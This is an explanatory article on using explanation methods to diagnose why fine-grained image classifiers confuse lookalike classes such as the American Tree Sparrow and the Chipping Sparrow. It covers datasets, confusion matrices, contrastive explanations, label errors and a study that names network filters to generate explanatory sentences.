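# Using explanations to find out why image classifiers confuse visually similar classes

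## Fine-grained recognition and what an explanation of an error must say

Fine-grained recognition is the classification of images into sub-categories that differ only in small details, such as species of sparrow, breeds of dog or models of aircraft. Many of the errors are between classes that look almost alike. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that labelled a photograph of an American Tree Sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow. Both birds are small and brownish with a reddish cap. Birders tell them apart by field marks, the visible traits that distinguish one species from another. The American Tree Sparrow has a two-coloured bill and a spot in the middle of its breast, and the Chipping Sparrow has neither.

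Researchers have built many methods for explaining a classifier's output. Wrong labels are a hard test for these methods, because a useful explanation has to identify what made the network score the wrong species higher, not just describe the bird correctly.

### The task and its datasets

In ordinary image classification, the presence of a part, such as a car's wheels or a person's legs, is often enough to identify the class. Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020), in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, point out that fine-grained classes share all their parts and differ in the shape or colour of those parts. Images within a class also vary widely, since the same bird species may be photographed perched, swimming or flying, in good light or bad. Two different sparrow species in the same pose can easily look more alike than one species in two different poses. A confusion is an error in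 which the classifier gives an image of one class the label of a similar class.

Five datasets recur in this research. The sizes below come from Anderson and colleagues and from *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

- Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- NABirds: 48,562 photographs in 555 classes of North American birds.
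- iNaturalist 2021: about 2.8 million photographs of 10,000 species, from a platform where volunteers upload and identify sightings of wild organisms.
- Stanford Dogs: 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds.
- FGVC Aircraft: 10,000 photographs of 100 aircraft models, at the level of the Boeing 707-320.

CUB dominates work on explanations because it comes with more than labels. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) lists a box around each bird, 15 marked body points such as the bill and the tail, yes/no attributes, and an outline of the bird. A researcher can therefore check whether a heat map falls on the bill when it should. CUB's difficulty is also less uniform than its reputation suggests. Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, matched its species to a current checklist and found 124 genera, 87 with a single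 species in the dataset. The other 113 species share 37 genera, so only a little over half of the species in CUB have a close relative among the possible wrong answers. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset averages over species with and without such a relative.

### How accurate classifiers are in 2025 and 2026

Dedicated classifiers do well on the older datasets. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, October 2026) reported 92.8% on CUB, 92.3% on NABirds, 95.1% on Stanford Dogs and 94.0% on FGVC Aircraft. Its network learns from written descriptions during training but classifies from the image alone. On a reduced version of iNaturalist 2021, the same method reached 76.5%. New methods tend to gain only a little on the older datasets. About 4% of CUB's labels are wrong, so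 a classifier could get a perfect score there only by reproducing those errors.

General multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, have lagged behind dedicated classifiers. In June 2026 Yu and colleagues compared such models, after extra training on each dataset, with the best dedicated classifiers they could find. The multimodal models scored 85.6% on CUB and 66.2% on FGVC Aircraft, while the dedicated classifiers scored 93.1% and 95.4%. Without extra training, the open model InternVL3 answered multiple-choice questions about CUB correctly 99.8% of the time when telling a bird from an insect, 90.8% when the options were different genera, and 61.2% when they were species of one genus. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost accuracy as the categories became finer.

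Scores fall much further when a model has to name the species without a list of options. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with photographs of 3,442 bird species. GPT-5 named the right species 10.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%, and BioCLIP, a model trained on images of organisms, 17.0%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since had successors. All three models got the genus right far more often, between 46% and 57% of the time. Part of the difficulty is the number of candidate species. When Lawrence and colleagues limited the candidates to species that live where the photograph was taken, the models' average score on a measure that rewards both accuracy and taxonomic precision rose from 57.2 to 88.1.

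iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*, a release note from late 2024, gives an older figure of 90.7% average accuracy for a model covering 94,758 taxa. These tests use different photographs and candidate lists, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. But accuracy drops towards the species level wherever it has been measured. In September 2026, *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* reported the same drop for small models that can run on field devices, which were correct 77–80% of the time for an animal's order and 37–44% for its species.

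### Where the errors fall

Accuracy gives the number of errors and nothing about their pattern. For that, researchers use a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the classifier can give. Here is a small one with invented counts, for 30 test photographs of each species:

| True species | Labelled American Tree | Labelled Chipping | Labelled Clay-colored |
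|---|---|---|---|
| American Tree Sparrow | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Chipping Sparrow | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| Clay-colored Sparrow | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers. The first row shows that the network labelled six tree sparrows as Chipping Sparrows. It made the opposite mistake only once, so this confusion runs mostly in one direction. The middle column shows that the network labelled 38 photographs as Chipping Sparrows although only 30 are, and the surplus comes from both neighbouring classes. This pattern suggests that the errors may come from what the network has learned about Chipping Sparrows rather than from some oddity of the tree sparrow photographs.

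A classifier can score low on a class without confusing it with any particular other class. Among the hardest animals in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* were the mule deer, at 3.1% correct, and the aardvark, at 17.1%. The models mistook the mule deer for another deer of its genus. They mistook the aardvark for a range of unrelated animals, as one would expect if they barely recognised the species. Only the mule deer errors call for an explanation of why the models chose one species over another.

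Real confusion matrices usually have few errors per cell. A matrix for CUB has 39,800 cells off the diagonal, and a classifier with 92.8% accuracy makes a little over 400 errors on the 5,794 test photographs. Each species has about 29 test photographs, so even a badly confused pair yields only a handful of examples. This makes it hard to distinguish a failure mode, a cause that produces many errors of the same kind, from a few isolated mistakes that happen to fall in the same cell.

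### From image to label

Finding the cause of an error requires knowing where the scores come from. A convolutional network, long the standard design, passes the image through layers of filters, each of which responds to some pattern. Each filter outputs a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the pattern appears. After the last of these layers, the network pools each map by averaging it over the whole grid (some designs take the maximum). This leaves one number per filter, called a feature, and discards the pattern's position. Newer classifiers are mostly transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare the patches with one another, but they also usually end with the step that matters most here, computing the class scores from the features.

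That step is the final linear layer. For each class it multiplies every feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. If the features are f₁ to fₙ and the weights for class A are a₁ to aₙ, the raw score or logit of class A is

z(A) = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

apart from a constant that many networks add for each class. To turn logits into probabilities, the network takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The class with the highest logit gets the label.

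Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network had only four features and that each responded to a trait with a name. Its scores for a photograph of a tree sparrow might come about like this:

| Feature | Value | Adds to American Tree | Adds to Chipping | Chipping minus Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish crown | 6.0 | 1.0 × 6.0 = 6.0 | 1.0 × 6.0 = 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Pale breast | 4.0 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | 0.0 |
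| Black line through the eye | 3.0 | 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.1 | +1.5 |
| Spot on the breast | 0.5 | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.0 × 0.5 = 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Logit | | 9.4 | 10.1 | +0.7 |

If no other class has an appreciable score, a lead of 0.7 gives Chipping Sparrow a probability of about 67% and the correct class about 33%. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, none of them named, which is why explanation methods are needed.

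### Regions, concepts and the choice of question

Attribution methods score each region of the image by how much it contributed to an output. The scores, called attributions, are usually drawn as a heat map. The simplest version follows from the arithmetic above. A logit that is a weighted sum of averages is also the average of one weighted sum per grid cell, and those sums can be drawn over the photograph. The heat map shows where the evidence was but not what it was, since a bright patch on a sparrow's head could mean that the classifier used the colour of the crown or the line through the eye.

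The other family of explanations uses concepts, which are patterns that people can name, such as "blue crown" or "blurry". Researchers can measure the role of each concept in a decision. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a rule that identifies the Chipping Sparrow in CUB by a grey nape, a striped back, and an upper tail that is not buff. A reader can compare this rule with a field guide, but cannot do the same with a heat map alone. These explanations are limited to a fixed list of concepts. If the network relied on a pattern missing from the list, the explanation will show the nearest listed concept instead or miss the pattern altogether.

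Either kind can go wrong by addressing the wrong question. In the table, the honest reply to "why Chipping Sparrow?" is the reddish crown, which supplies 6.0 of the 10.1 points. It is also useless, because the crown supplies the same 6.0 points to the tree sparrow. Subtracting one logit from the other removes what the classes share:

z(B) − z(A) = (b₁ − a₁)f₁ + (b₂ − a₂)f₂ + … + (bₙ − aₙ)fₙ

The deciding feature is now the line through the eye. An answer to "why B rather than A?" is a contrastive explanation. Such explanations are useful because ordinary heat maps for two similar classes can highlight the same features. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares two such maps of a Blue Grosbeak photograph, one for the correct class and one for the Grandala, another blue bird. The maps were nearly identical because the blue body raised both scores. The rule for the Chipping Sparrow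 is similarly weak as a contrastive explanation, since a grey nape and a striped back do little to exclude a tree sparrow.

A counterfactual explanation finds a change to the image or its features that would have changed the network's prediction to a different class. In this example, if the response to the breast spot had been 1.0 instead of 0.5, the tree sparrow's score would have risen to 10.2 and the label would have been correct.

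### What a diagnosis has to deliver

Several different faults could explain those numbers. The network may rely on a spurious cue, a pattern that often appears with a class in the training data but does not determine whether a bird belongs to it, such as a kind of background. The photograph may be blurred, or taken from an angle that hides the breast. The label in the dataset may be wrong and the network right. Each fault needs a different fix, so an explanation that fits all of them equally well does not identify the cause of the error.

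A diagnosis must above all be faithful, meaning that it must describe what the network actually used. A plausible explanation may fail this test. It can list true field marks of the bird in the picture that had no influence on the score, and a reader who knows birds will find it convincing because the marks are correct. A fluent explanation can also be wrong about the photograph. Lawrence and colleagues collected bird photographs that people could not identify to species and recorded why. When the obstacle was the camera angle or something in front of the bird, and the model Qwen2.5-VL declined to answer and gave a reason, the reason was poor image quality in 42% of cases.

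The cause must also be specific to the pair of classes. Zhang and colleagues include this requirement in their measure of heat map quality. They mask the pixels that the map marks as most important, record how far the network's confidence in the target class falls, and subtract the fall in its confidence in the most similar class. A map that covers the whole bird scores badly because masking the whole bird lowers confidence in both classes.

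Their procedure also gives diagnoses that can be tested by changing something. If the line through the eye made the classifier favor the Chipping Sparrow, then removing the line from the photograph, or turning down the feature that responds to it, should shrink the Chipping Sparrow's lead. If the lead does not change, the diagnosis is wrong. A smaller lead is harder to interpret, because a masked photograph looks unlike anything in the training data and the mask itself may change the scores.

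Tests of this kind check one explanation at a time. To judge a method as a whole, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, and ordinary networks don't have any. They therefore create a planted fault, a deliberate defect in a model or its data, and check whether the method finds it.

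## The different causes of a confusion

Unlike a planted fault, an ordinary error has no record of its cause, so someone has to list the possible causes before any method can choose among them. There are at least seven possible causes when a network labels an American Tree Sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow. The details in this table are invented.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
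|---|---|---|
| Near-identical classes | The two species differ so little that their scores come out almost level | Errors run in both directions and occur in clear photographs too |
| Wrong feature of the animal | The network relies on the line through the eye and ignores the breast spot | Painting out the eye line shifts the scores, and painting out the breast spot does not |
| Cue in the background | Chipping Sparrows often stood on lawns in the training photographs, and this bird stands on one | Putting the bird on another background corrects the label |
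| Pose or plumage rare in training | The bird is in flight, and nearly all the tree sparrows in training were perched | Errors gather in that pose and become fewer when training includes more of it |
| Poor photograph | Blur has wiped out the breast spot | A sharp photograph of the same bird gets the right label |
| Wrong subject in the frame | A Chipping Sparrow sits in front, with the tree sparrow at the edge | Cropping the photograph to the tree sparrow corrects the label |
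| Wrong label in the dataset | The bird really is a Chipping Sparrow | Experts who have seen neither the label nor the prediction call it a Chipping Sparrow |

More than one row can apply to the same photograph. Blur may explain why the tree sparrow no longer scored highest, while the lawn explains why the Chipping Sparrow did, rather than some other brown bird. A diagnosis of blur alone would be correct but would miss the lawn's effect, which retraining could fix.

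Errors caused by near-identical classes are easy to confuse with errors caused by the network relying on the wrong feature of the animal, since both recur between the same two species in good photographs. The two causes differ in whether the picture shows a usable difference between the species. If the breast spot is plainly visible and the network hardly responds to it, the birds' similarity made the error likely, but the error still comes from the network's failure to use the spot.

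Backgrounds can also cause confusion in two ways. The network may have learned to associate lawns with Chipping Sparrows, or it may never have seen a tree sparrow on a lawn and so respond weakly to the whole picture. Swapping the background could correct the label in either case. Pasting the lawn behind a third species would help tell the two cases apart, because a learned association should raise the Chipping Sparrow's score there too.

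### Images that defeated every classifier

In 2020 Anderson and colleagues tried to find out which causes occur in practice. They trained five general-purpose networks and five methods designed for fine-grained recognition on eight datasets. They then scored each test image by how many of the five specialised models labelled it correctly, from zero for a hard image to five for an easy one.

A wrong label would make an easy image look hard, so Anderson and colleagues needed clean labels. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues had asked bird experts to check CUB for *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015), and Anderson and colleagues used the corrections to build a version called CUB++. They also dropped the photographs whose true species is not among CUB's 200. That left 5,661 test images, and all five models misclassified 192 of them (3.4%).

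The number of images that every model gets wrong depends on how different the models are. When Anderson and colleagues trained each method five times, between 4% and 7% of the CUB++ images, depending on the method, were misclassified every time. Some images that one method always got wrong were therefore classified correctly at least once by another. Unless the second method was lucky, those photographs contained enough information, and the classifier caused the errors.

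The 192 images aren't necessarily the ones that can't be identified, because all five models learned from the same training photographs and could share the same gaps. Also, if a photograph leaves two species possible and each model picks one at random, all five will be wrong in only 1 case out of 32, so most such photographs would have two or three models right. Real models don't guess independently, which weakens the effect, but the hard subset still favours errors that models share over ambiguous photographs.

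Anderson and colleagues went through the 192 images by eye and sorted them into four groups:

- Similar class confusion: the species is hard to tell from one or more others.
- Non-target subject: the labelled bird is off to one side, shares the frame with other animals, or has left only a nest or a feather.
- Inadequate representation: the training set has little that resembles the image, because of the bird's pose, age or sex or because of the background.
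- Poor quality: the image is blurred, dark or taken from too far away, or something blocks the view of an important mark.

They did the same with several hundred errors from a second new dataset, iCub100, and only 0.66% fitted none of the groups. Non-target subjects were more common in iCub100 than in CUB++.

The remainder is small partly because the groups, which Anderson and colleagues call subjective, are defined broadly enough to fit almost any error. Similar class confusion is defined by the species, so any misclassified photograph of a tern qualifies, even a blurred one. The sorting also used only the photographs, not the networks' features or heat maps. A photograph can't show that a network used the line through a bird's eye, so there is no group for errors caused by using the wrong feature of the animal. The groups include unfamiliar backgrounds but not backgrounds that the network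 has wrongly learned to rely on.

Diagnosing inadequate representation probably involves the most guesswork. Every model misclassified one photograph of a Pomarine Jaeger, a seabird, and Anderson and colleagues put this down to a lack of training images of the species in that pose. This is plausible, because CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, and *Fair Comparison* (2021) points out that even with more than 20, it would be hard to cover six poses of a Blue Jay in good proportion. CUB's photographs also have to cover differences in plumage, since it puts all sexes, ages and plumages under one species name, while the experts behind NABirds gave separate classes to those that look different. But the 2020 study did not include the direct test, which would have been to add jaegers in that pose, retrain, and see whether the error went away.

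### The same species in other photographs

iCub100 has up to 100 photographs for each of CUB's 200 species, 19,698 in all, taken from iNaturalist. Models that reached nearly 90% on CUB got only about 50% of them right. The species are the same in both datasets, so the fall can't come from lookalikes alone. Something about the photographs must have changed.

Part of the answer is how CUB's creators collected it. They searched the photo site Flickr for each species and paid crowd workers to filter the results, and the workers tended to throw out difficult pictures. Van Horn and colleagues found that this filtering had removed, on average, 11.6% of the correct photographs of a species. Nobody filtered iCub100 by hand. Some of its pictures show only nests or eggs, and misclassifying one of those does not mean that a classifier confuses the way two birds look.

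Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2024), in *Elusive Images*, repeated the exercise after removing images showing large flocks or several species, which left 16,876 images. They trained 30 classifiers by running six methods five times each. Each of the 200 species still had at least one error across the 30 classifiers.

This time Anderson and colleagues measured some of the suspected causes. Smaller birds were harder to classify in the iNaturalist photographs and in NABirds, but object size made little difference in most of the other datasets. The object's position in the frame hardly mattered in any of them. They did not measure pose, obstructions, distracting objects, blur or lighting, mostly because these are hard to define or need labels that did not exist. They also warn against assuming that a visible oddity caused the error. Some of the photographs that most classifiers got wrong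 have nothing obviously wrong with them, and Anderson and colleagues consider these arguably the most interesting because they ought to be solvable.

The pattern of errors gives evidence about the cause without anyone having to judge the images by eye. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* compared clear photographs with pictures from camera traps, automatic cameras left in the field. The accuracy of the specialist model BioCLIP fell from 89.0% to 71.0% on the camera-trap pictures, and all the models tested became less accurate at identifying genus and family as well as species. If the pictures had hidden only the small marks that separate close relatives, the models should still have identified the genus, so the animals were probably hard to make out altogether. But camera-trap pictures also differ in background and framing, and the comparison can't separate their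 effects from those of blur and darkness.

### Wrong labels

The experts who checked CUB found 494 wrong labels, a little over 4% of the dataset. Of the mislabeled birds, 252 belonged to species not in CUB, and 242 belonged to another of its 200 species.

Errors like these are likely to affect the same species that classifiers confuse. Van Horn and colleagues quizzed crowd workers and experienced birders on 37 kinds of sparrow and let them browse example photographs. The combined answers of ten crowd workers were still wrong more than 30% of the time, and a single birder did better than the ten together. A majority vote removes random slips but can't correct a mistake that most voters make.

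The damage wrong labels do depends on where they are. They do little harm in the training set. Van Horn and colleagues found that mislabelling 5% to 15% of the training images raised the error rate by far less than that, and that training on CUB's own flawed labels worked about as well as training on the corrected ones. Having fewer photographs was worse, as halving one training set lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%.

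A wrong label in the test set makes a correct answer count as an error. Every method that Anderson and colleagues tried scored 2 to 3 points higher on CUB++ than on CUB. Noise in training matters so little that most of this gain probably came from the cleaner test set. In CUB's original test set, 262 of the 5,794 labels are wrong, so someone who named every bird correctly would score 95.5%, only about two points above the best dedicated classifiers of 2026.

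Mislabelled images are concentrated among those that appear hardest to classify. The supplement to *Elusive Images* (2024) examines the 129 mislabelled test photographs whose true species is in CUB. All 30 classifiers were marked wrong on 72 of them. After the labels were corrected, all 30 were right on 49 of those 72, and all were still wrong on only 8. The corrections reduced the share of test images that no classifier got right from 3.8% to 2.7%.

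Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for this effect. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, f the share of images that every model misses, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that every model misses. The share of wrong labels among the missed images is then

θ = πc / f

For CUB, counting only the 129 photographs above, π is 2.2%, c is 56% and f is 3.8%. This makes θ about 33%, so labels that are rare in the dataset as a whole account for a third of the apparently impossible images. As classifiers improve, they miss fewer correctly labelled images, so f falls and this share rises.

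On ImageNet, a general dataset of 1,000 classes, the effect is stronger. Guo ran 66 classifiers on its validation images and found that 61% of the images every classifier missed had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, much like the problem of the wrong subject in the frame. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. The corrected labels in CUB++ protected the 2020 study from much of this. Its iCub100 errors lacked that protection because the labels rest on agreement among iNaturalist users, with no separate expert check.

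Relabelling doesn't settle which labels are right either. The two independent relabellings of ImageNet that Guo used agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven people who were not wildlife experts for one of them, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). In an earlier case study of difficult images on which the multimodal model GPT-4o had disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. That study's companion, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), left out most fine-grained wildlife classes because they were too challenging to annotate. Label checks are therefore least reliable for the classes that are most often confused. Heat maps alone can't show whether a test label is right, because the map for the predicted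 species is the same either way.

### When the image does not hold the answer

Even the best possible classifier will get some correctly labeled images wrong. Suppose a sparrow faces away from the camera, hiding its bill and breast, and nothing else visible distinguishes a tree sparrow from a chipping sparrow. Let p be the share of tree sparrows among all photographs that look like this one. The best classifier always predicts the species that is more common among those photographs, and its error rate on them is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.3, it predicts "Chipping Sparrow" every time and is wrong about 30% of the time.

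A single error of that kind doesn't show a defect in the model, but an error rate above 30% on such pictures does. Misplaced confidence is also a defect, even when the label is correct. For example, a network might give the Chipping Sparrow a probability of 95% when the picture supports only 70%.

The four groups of 2020 fit this case badly. If a branch covers the breast, the photograph counts as poor quality. If the bird's own body covers it, the error fits most naturally under inadequate representation, on the grounds that few training photographs show sparrows from behind. But more photographs from behind won't reveal a spot on the front. They could only teach the network how often each species appears in that view, or teach it to use some other difference that people have overlooked. Grouping errors by how the picture looks therefore puts errors that more data could fix in the same group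 as errors that it couldn't.

Terns raise a harder question, because the bird may be in full view. The Common Tern was the second hardest species in CUB++, with 48.83% accuracy, and Anderson and colleagues say that people also struggle to tell it from the Arctic, the Elegant and other terns. Choosing at random among just four terns would give 25%, so the networks were picking up something. In their later study, Anderson and colleagues measured how badly classifiers separate a pair of species. For each photograph they took the probability of species A and the probability of species B and treated the two as a point. Photographs of A give one cloud of points, P, and photographs of B another, Q. The distance between the clouds is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

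S(P, Q) = ½ [ Σ P log(P/Q) + Σ Q log(Q/P) ]

Overlapping clouds give a low value. The Common Tern and the Forster's Tern scored 0.52, while the Common Tern and the American Pipit, a small brown songbird, scored 35.91. The value measures how well the classifiers separated two species, so it would also be low for two species with a clear difference that every network had failed to learn.

A list of likely alternatives also doesn't show what caused a confusion. In *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one classifier ranked the right CUB species first for 85.83% of photographs and in its top ten for 98.63%, so the right species was in the top ten for about nine in ten of its errors. Lookalike species would produce that result, but so would blur or a misleading background.

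Human difficulty is also weak evidence that a photograph is undecidable, unless the humans are experts. A birder could name many birds that the crowd workers in the sparrow quiz would have called impossible to identify. A better standard is that experts who see only the photograph, without the place or date, can't agree on the species or decline to name one. RealBirdID, Lawrence and colleagues' collection of bird photographs that people could not identify to species, comes close to this standard.

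Telling similar species apart can depend on knowing where a photograph was taken. Volkov and colleagues describe an ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" that shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert because the two evolved similar bodies independently. The annotators confirmed the species by searching for other copies of the picture and tracing it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so they relied on information outside the image. A classifier given only the pixels might also have been unable to identify the snake, and giving it the location would have helped more than another round of training.

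Multimodal models are unreliable for checking whether the decisive mark is visible. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 such models, which averaged 0.341 on questions about which parts of a bird are visible and 0.574 on questions about its traits. The gap may arise because a model that has recognised a cardinal can answer that the wing is red without examining the wing. A model that works this way could report a breast spot on a bird with its back to the camera.

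A more direct check is to train a simple linear classifier on the network's features. Yu and colleagues did this with multimodal models and compared the classifier's accuracy with that of the models' answers in conversation. If the classifier can separate two species in new photographs but the model's answers can't, the difference is present in both the photographs and the features, and the model fails to use it when naming the species. In their tests, some failures came from features that did not separate the categories well, some from a weak link between features and names, and some from categories that the training data barely covered.

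## Explaining errors in words: the sparrow study

A network's features have no names, even when they separate two species. In 2018 Guo and colleagues, who described the network that mistook a tree sparrow for a Chipping Sparrow, proposed a way to name features automatically and explain a prediction in a sentence. They used these sentences to debug a bird classifier and described three kinds of error.

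Two of the four authors later revised the work and published it at a workshop as *Semantic Network Interpretation* (Guo and Farrell, 2022). The method and the three errors stayed the same, but the tests of the method changed almost completely.

### Naming the filters

Guo and colleagues trained the classifier, a standard convolutional network called ResNet-50, first on ImageNet and then on CUB. They cropped each photograph to the box around the bird to reduce the effect of the background. The names came from the five captions that people had written for each CUB photograph. A program extracted phrases that join an adjective to a noun, such as "orange beak", which gave 9,649 attributes. CUB also has its own list of 312 yes/no attributes, but Guo and Farrell considered the caption phrases more varied and detailed.

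Captions describe photographs, not filters, so the method links the two through the photographs. If a filter responds strongly to many photographs whose captions mention a blue head, it probably has something to do with blue heads. Guo and colleagues wrote this as Bayes' rule. For an attribute t and a filter f,

p(t|f) ∝ p(f|t) × p(t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For p(t) they used TF-IDF, a weight from text search that is high for phrases found in few captions, so "orange beak" counts for more than "small bird". For p(f|t) they added up the filter's feature values over all photographs whose captions contain the attribute:

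p(t|f) ∝ TF-IDF(t) × Σ φ(f(x)), summed over the photographs x with attribute t

Here φ(f(x)) is the filter's pooled output for photograph x. The displayed formulas in the revised version have products where the original has sums. This is probably a misprint, since one line of the derivation still has the sum. Also, with a product, a single photograph with zero filter output would rule out the attribute.

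Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two filters, three attributes and three training photographs:

| Photograph | Attributes in its captions | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red crown, white breast | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | red crown, long tail | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | white breast, long tail | 0 | 4 |

Filter A's total is 6 + 3 = 9 for "red crown", 6 for "white breast" and 3 for "long tail". Suppose the TF-IDF weight is 0.5 for "white breast", because it is a common phrase, and 1 for the other two. The weighted totals are then 9, 3 and 3, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The same steps for filter B give 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Filter A now stands mainly for "red crown" and filter B for "long tail".

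This calculation gives every phrase in a photograph's captions equal credit for the filter's response. If a filter responds to the bill, "long tail" still gets credit. Guo and colleagues expected these errors to cancel out over thousands of photographs, because the right attribute would recur while the others varied. That works for traits that vary independently. But birds of the same species tend to share the same traits, so a filter that responds to one trait will also build up high totals for the others.

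### From filters to a sentence

To explain a prediction, the method asks how much each filter contributed to the class score. This is the filter's feature value multiplied by the class weight in the final linear layer. The contributions then weight the filters' attributes. For photograph x and class c,

p(t|x,c) ∝ Σ p(t|f) × φ(f(x)) × w(f,c), summed over all filters f

where w(f,c) is the weight that connects filter f to class c. The attributes with the highest values go into a fixed template of the form "This is a … because it has …". Guo and Farrell chose a template over a text-generating network because a second network would add uncertainty of its own.

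Now suppose the two-filter network gets a photograph of a tree sparrow and both filters have a value of 2:

| | American Tree Sparrow | Chipping Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A adds | 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 | 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Filter B adds | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Share of A and B in the logit | 80% and 20% | 40% and 60% |
| "red crown" | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
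| "white breast" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "long tail" | 0.28 | 0.44 |

When each sentence lists two attributes, the Chipping Sparrow's are "long tail" and "red crown", and the Tree Sparrow's are the same two in the opposite order. Filter A did not contribute to the error, because it added 2.0 points to each species' score. Subtracting one species' contributions from the other's before looking up the attribute names would have left only filter B. Guo and colleagues instead put the two sentences side by side, so readers have to do the subtraction themselves.

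The template can also describe only features that a bird has. A filter with a negative weight can lower a class's score, but a negative contribution can't be used in a formula for probabilities or in a sentence with "because it has". If the network had missed a breast spot that should have counted against the Chipping Sparrow, the template couldn't express that.

### Three errors

Guo and colleagues generated sentences for every misclassified test photograph, one for the species on the label and one for the species the network chose. They presented three cases in detail:

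| Label in CUB | Attributes given for it | Network's prediction | Attributes given for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree Sparrow | black throat, white breast, short beak, brown and red crown | Chipping Sparrow | long tail, white breast, short beak, brown and red crown |
| Seaside Sparrow | brown and yellow crown, black throat, yellow eyebrow, short beak | Blue Grosbeak | brown and blue crown, black throat, short beak, blue head |
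| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | bright yellow breast, red crown, gray head | Yellow Warbler | red and yellow body, yellow crown, yellow head, yellow breast |

The sentences for the tree sparrow differ in one attribute out of four. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network had wrongly treated a long tail as a mark of the Chipping Sparrow. They noted that the species also differ in the colour of the eye stripe, which is reddish brown in the tree sparrow and black in the Chipping Sparrow. Neither sentence includes the eye stripe, the breast spot or the two-coloured bill. "Black throat" is also wrong for the tree sparrow, whose throat is grey.

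The researchers thought the most common source of error in the dataset was the failure to learn distinguishing features, but they gave no count. Their evidence was that the right field marks were missing from the sentences. That could mean either that the network ignored the breast spot or that the filters responding to the spot had been given other names because few captions mention it.

The Seaside Sparrow is a dull bird with no blue on its head. Guo and colleagues attributed the error to a poor photograph, which they thought had activated filters for blue heads and blue crowns. They added that the deeper cause was complex, since a robust network would have handled small disturbances in the image. Their account is reasonable, but the sentence is weak evidence for it. The class weights for Blue Grosbeak presumably favour filters for blue, so even a faint response could put "blue head" into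 the sentence. It would have helped to compare the same filters' responses to a good photograph of a Seaside Sparrow, or to degrade a good photograph in a controlled test.

In the flycatcher case, a bird expert identified the bird as a Yellow Warbler, so the network was right and CUB's label was wrong. The sentence for the warbler fits that species well, while the one for the flycatcher combines a red crown with a grey head and doesn't describe a real bird. It might therefore be useful to have someone check a label when the sentence for the labelled species is awkward and the one for the predicted species is sensible. But the method would also produce a sensible warbler sentence if the network mistook a yellowish flycatcher for a warbler, so an expert was needed to determine whether the network or the label was wrong.

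### How well the names and sentences held up

The original study tested the filter names by using them to find body parts. For each attribute, Guo and colleagues combined the filters' feature maps, weighted by p(t|f), and took the point with the highest value. They counted that point as correct if it fell close enough to the matching body point marked in CUB. One baseline chose a random point, and the other used the same filter weights for every attribute.

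| Allowed distance, as a share of the bird's size | Random point | Same weights for every attribute | Filter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 28.1% | 38.7% |
| 0.3 | 28.3% | 47.5% | 60.9% |

At a distance of 0.2, the method was 26.1 percentage points better than chance. The map that ignored the attribute was already 15.5 points better than chance, so the attribute names added 10.6 points. The names therefore carry information about where a trait is, but the method still put most attributes in the wrong place. The test covered only the 50 most frequent attributes with a matching body point, and the method may do worse on rarer ones.

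Guo and colleagues also searched the test photographs for attributes in the generated sentences and compared the results with the captions. The search found 30.9% of the photographs whose captions had the attribute and correctly left out 92.9% of the others. They reported an "accuracy" of 27.9%, which is probably the share of retrieved photographs whose captions had the attribute. It can't be the overall share of correct decisions, because that would have to lie between the other two figures. Captions leave out many visible traits, so all three numbers are rough.

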